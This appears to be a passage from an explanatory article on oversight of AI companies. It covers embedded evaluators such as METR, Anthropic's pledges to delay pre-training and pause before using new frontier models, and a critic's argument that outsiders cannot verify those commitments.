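Scher's catalogue includes full-time auditors at AI companies, modelled on the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that he wants organisations such as METR to have continuing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as an employee would. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

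METR had already seen unreleased models at several companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report earlier in the year. McCandlish said that METR's later assessment of acceleration at Anthropic also began well before the September pledge and was separate from it. Embedded evaluators would stay, so they could repeat the measurements and notice a change of pace as it happened. Whether the public learned of it would still depend on what the company let them publish.

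On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with two new commitments. Anthropic would delay the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Safety and security research would be exempt.

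Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date, will not see the new one, and cannot observe the 14 days. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company decides which work counts as safety research. An evaluator with access to the job logs could check when training began and who used the new model during the 14 days, but would still have to judge what the work was for.
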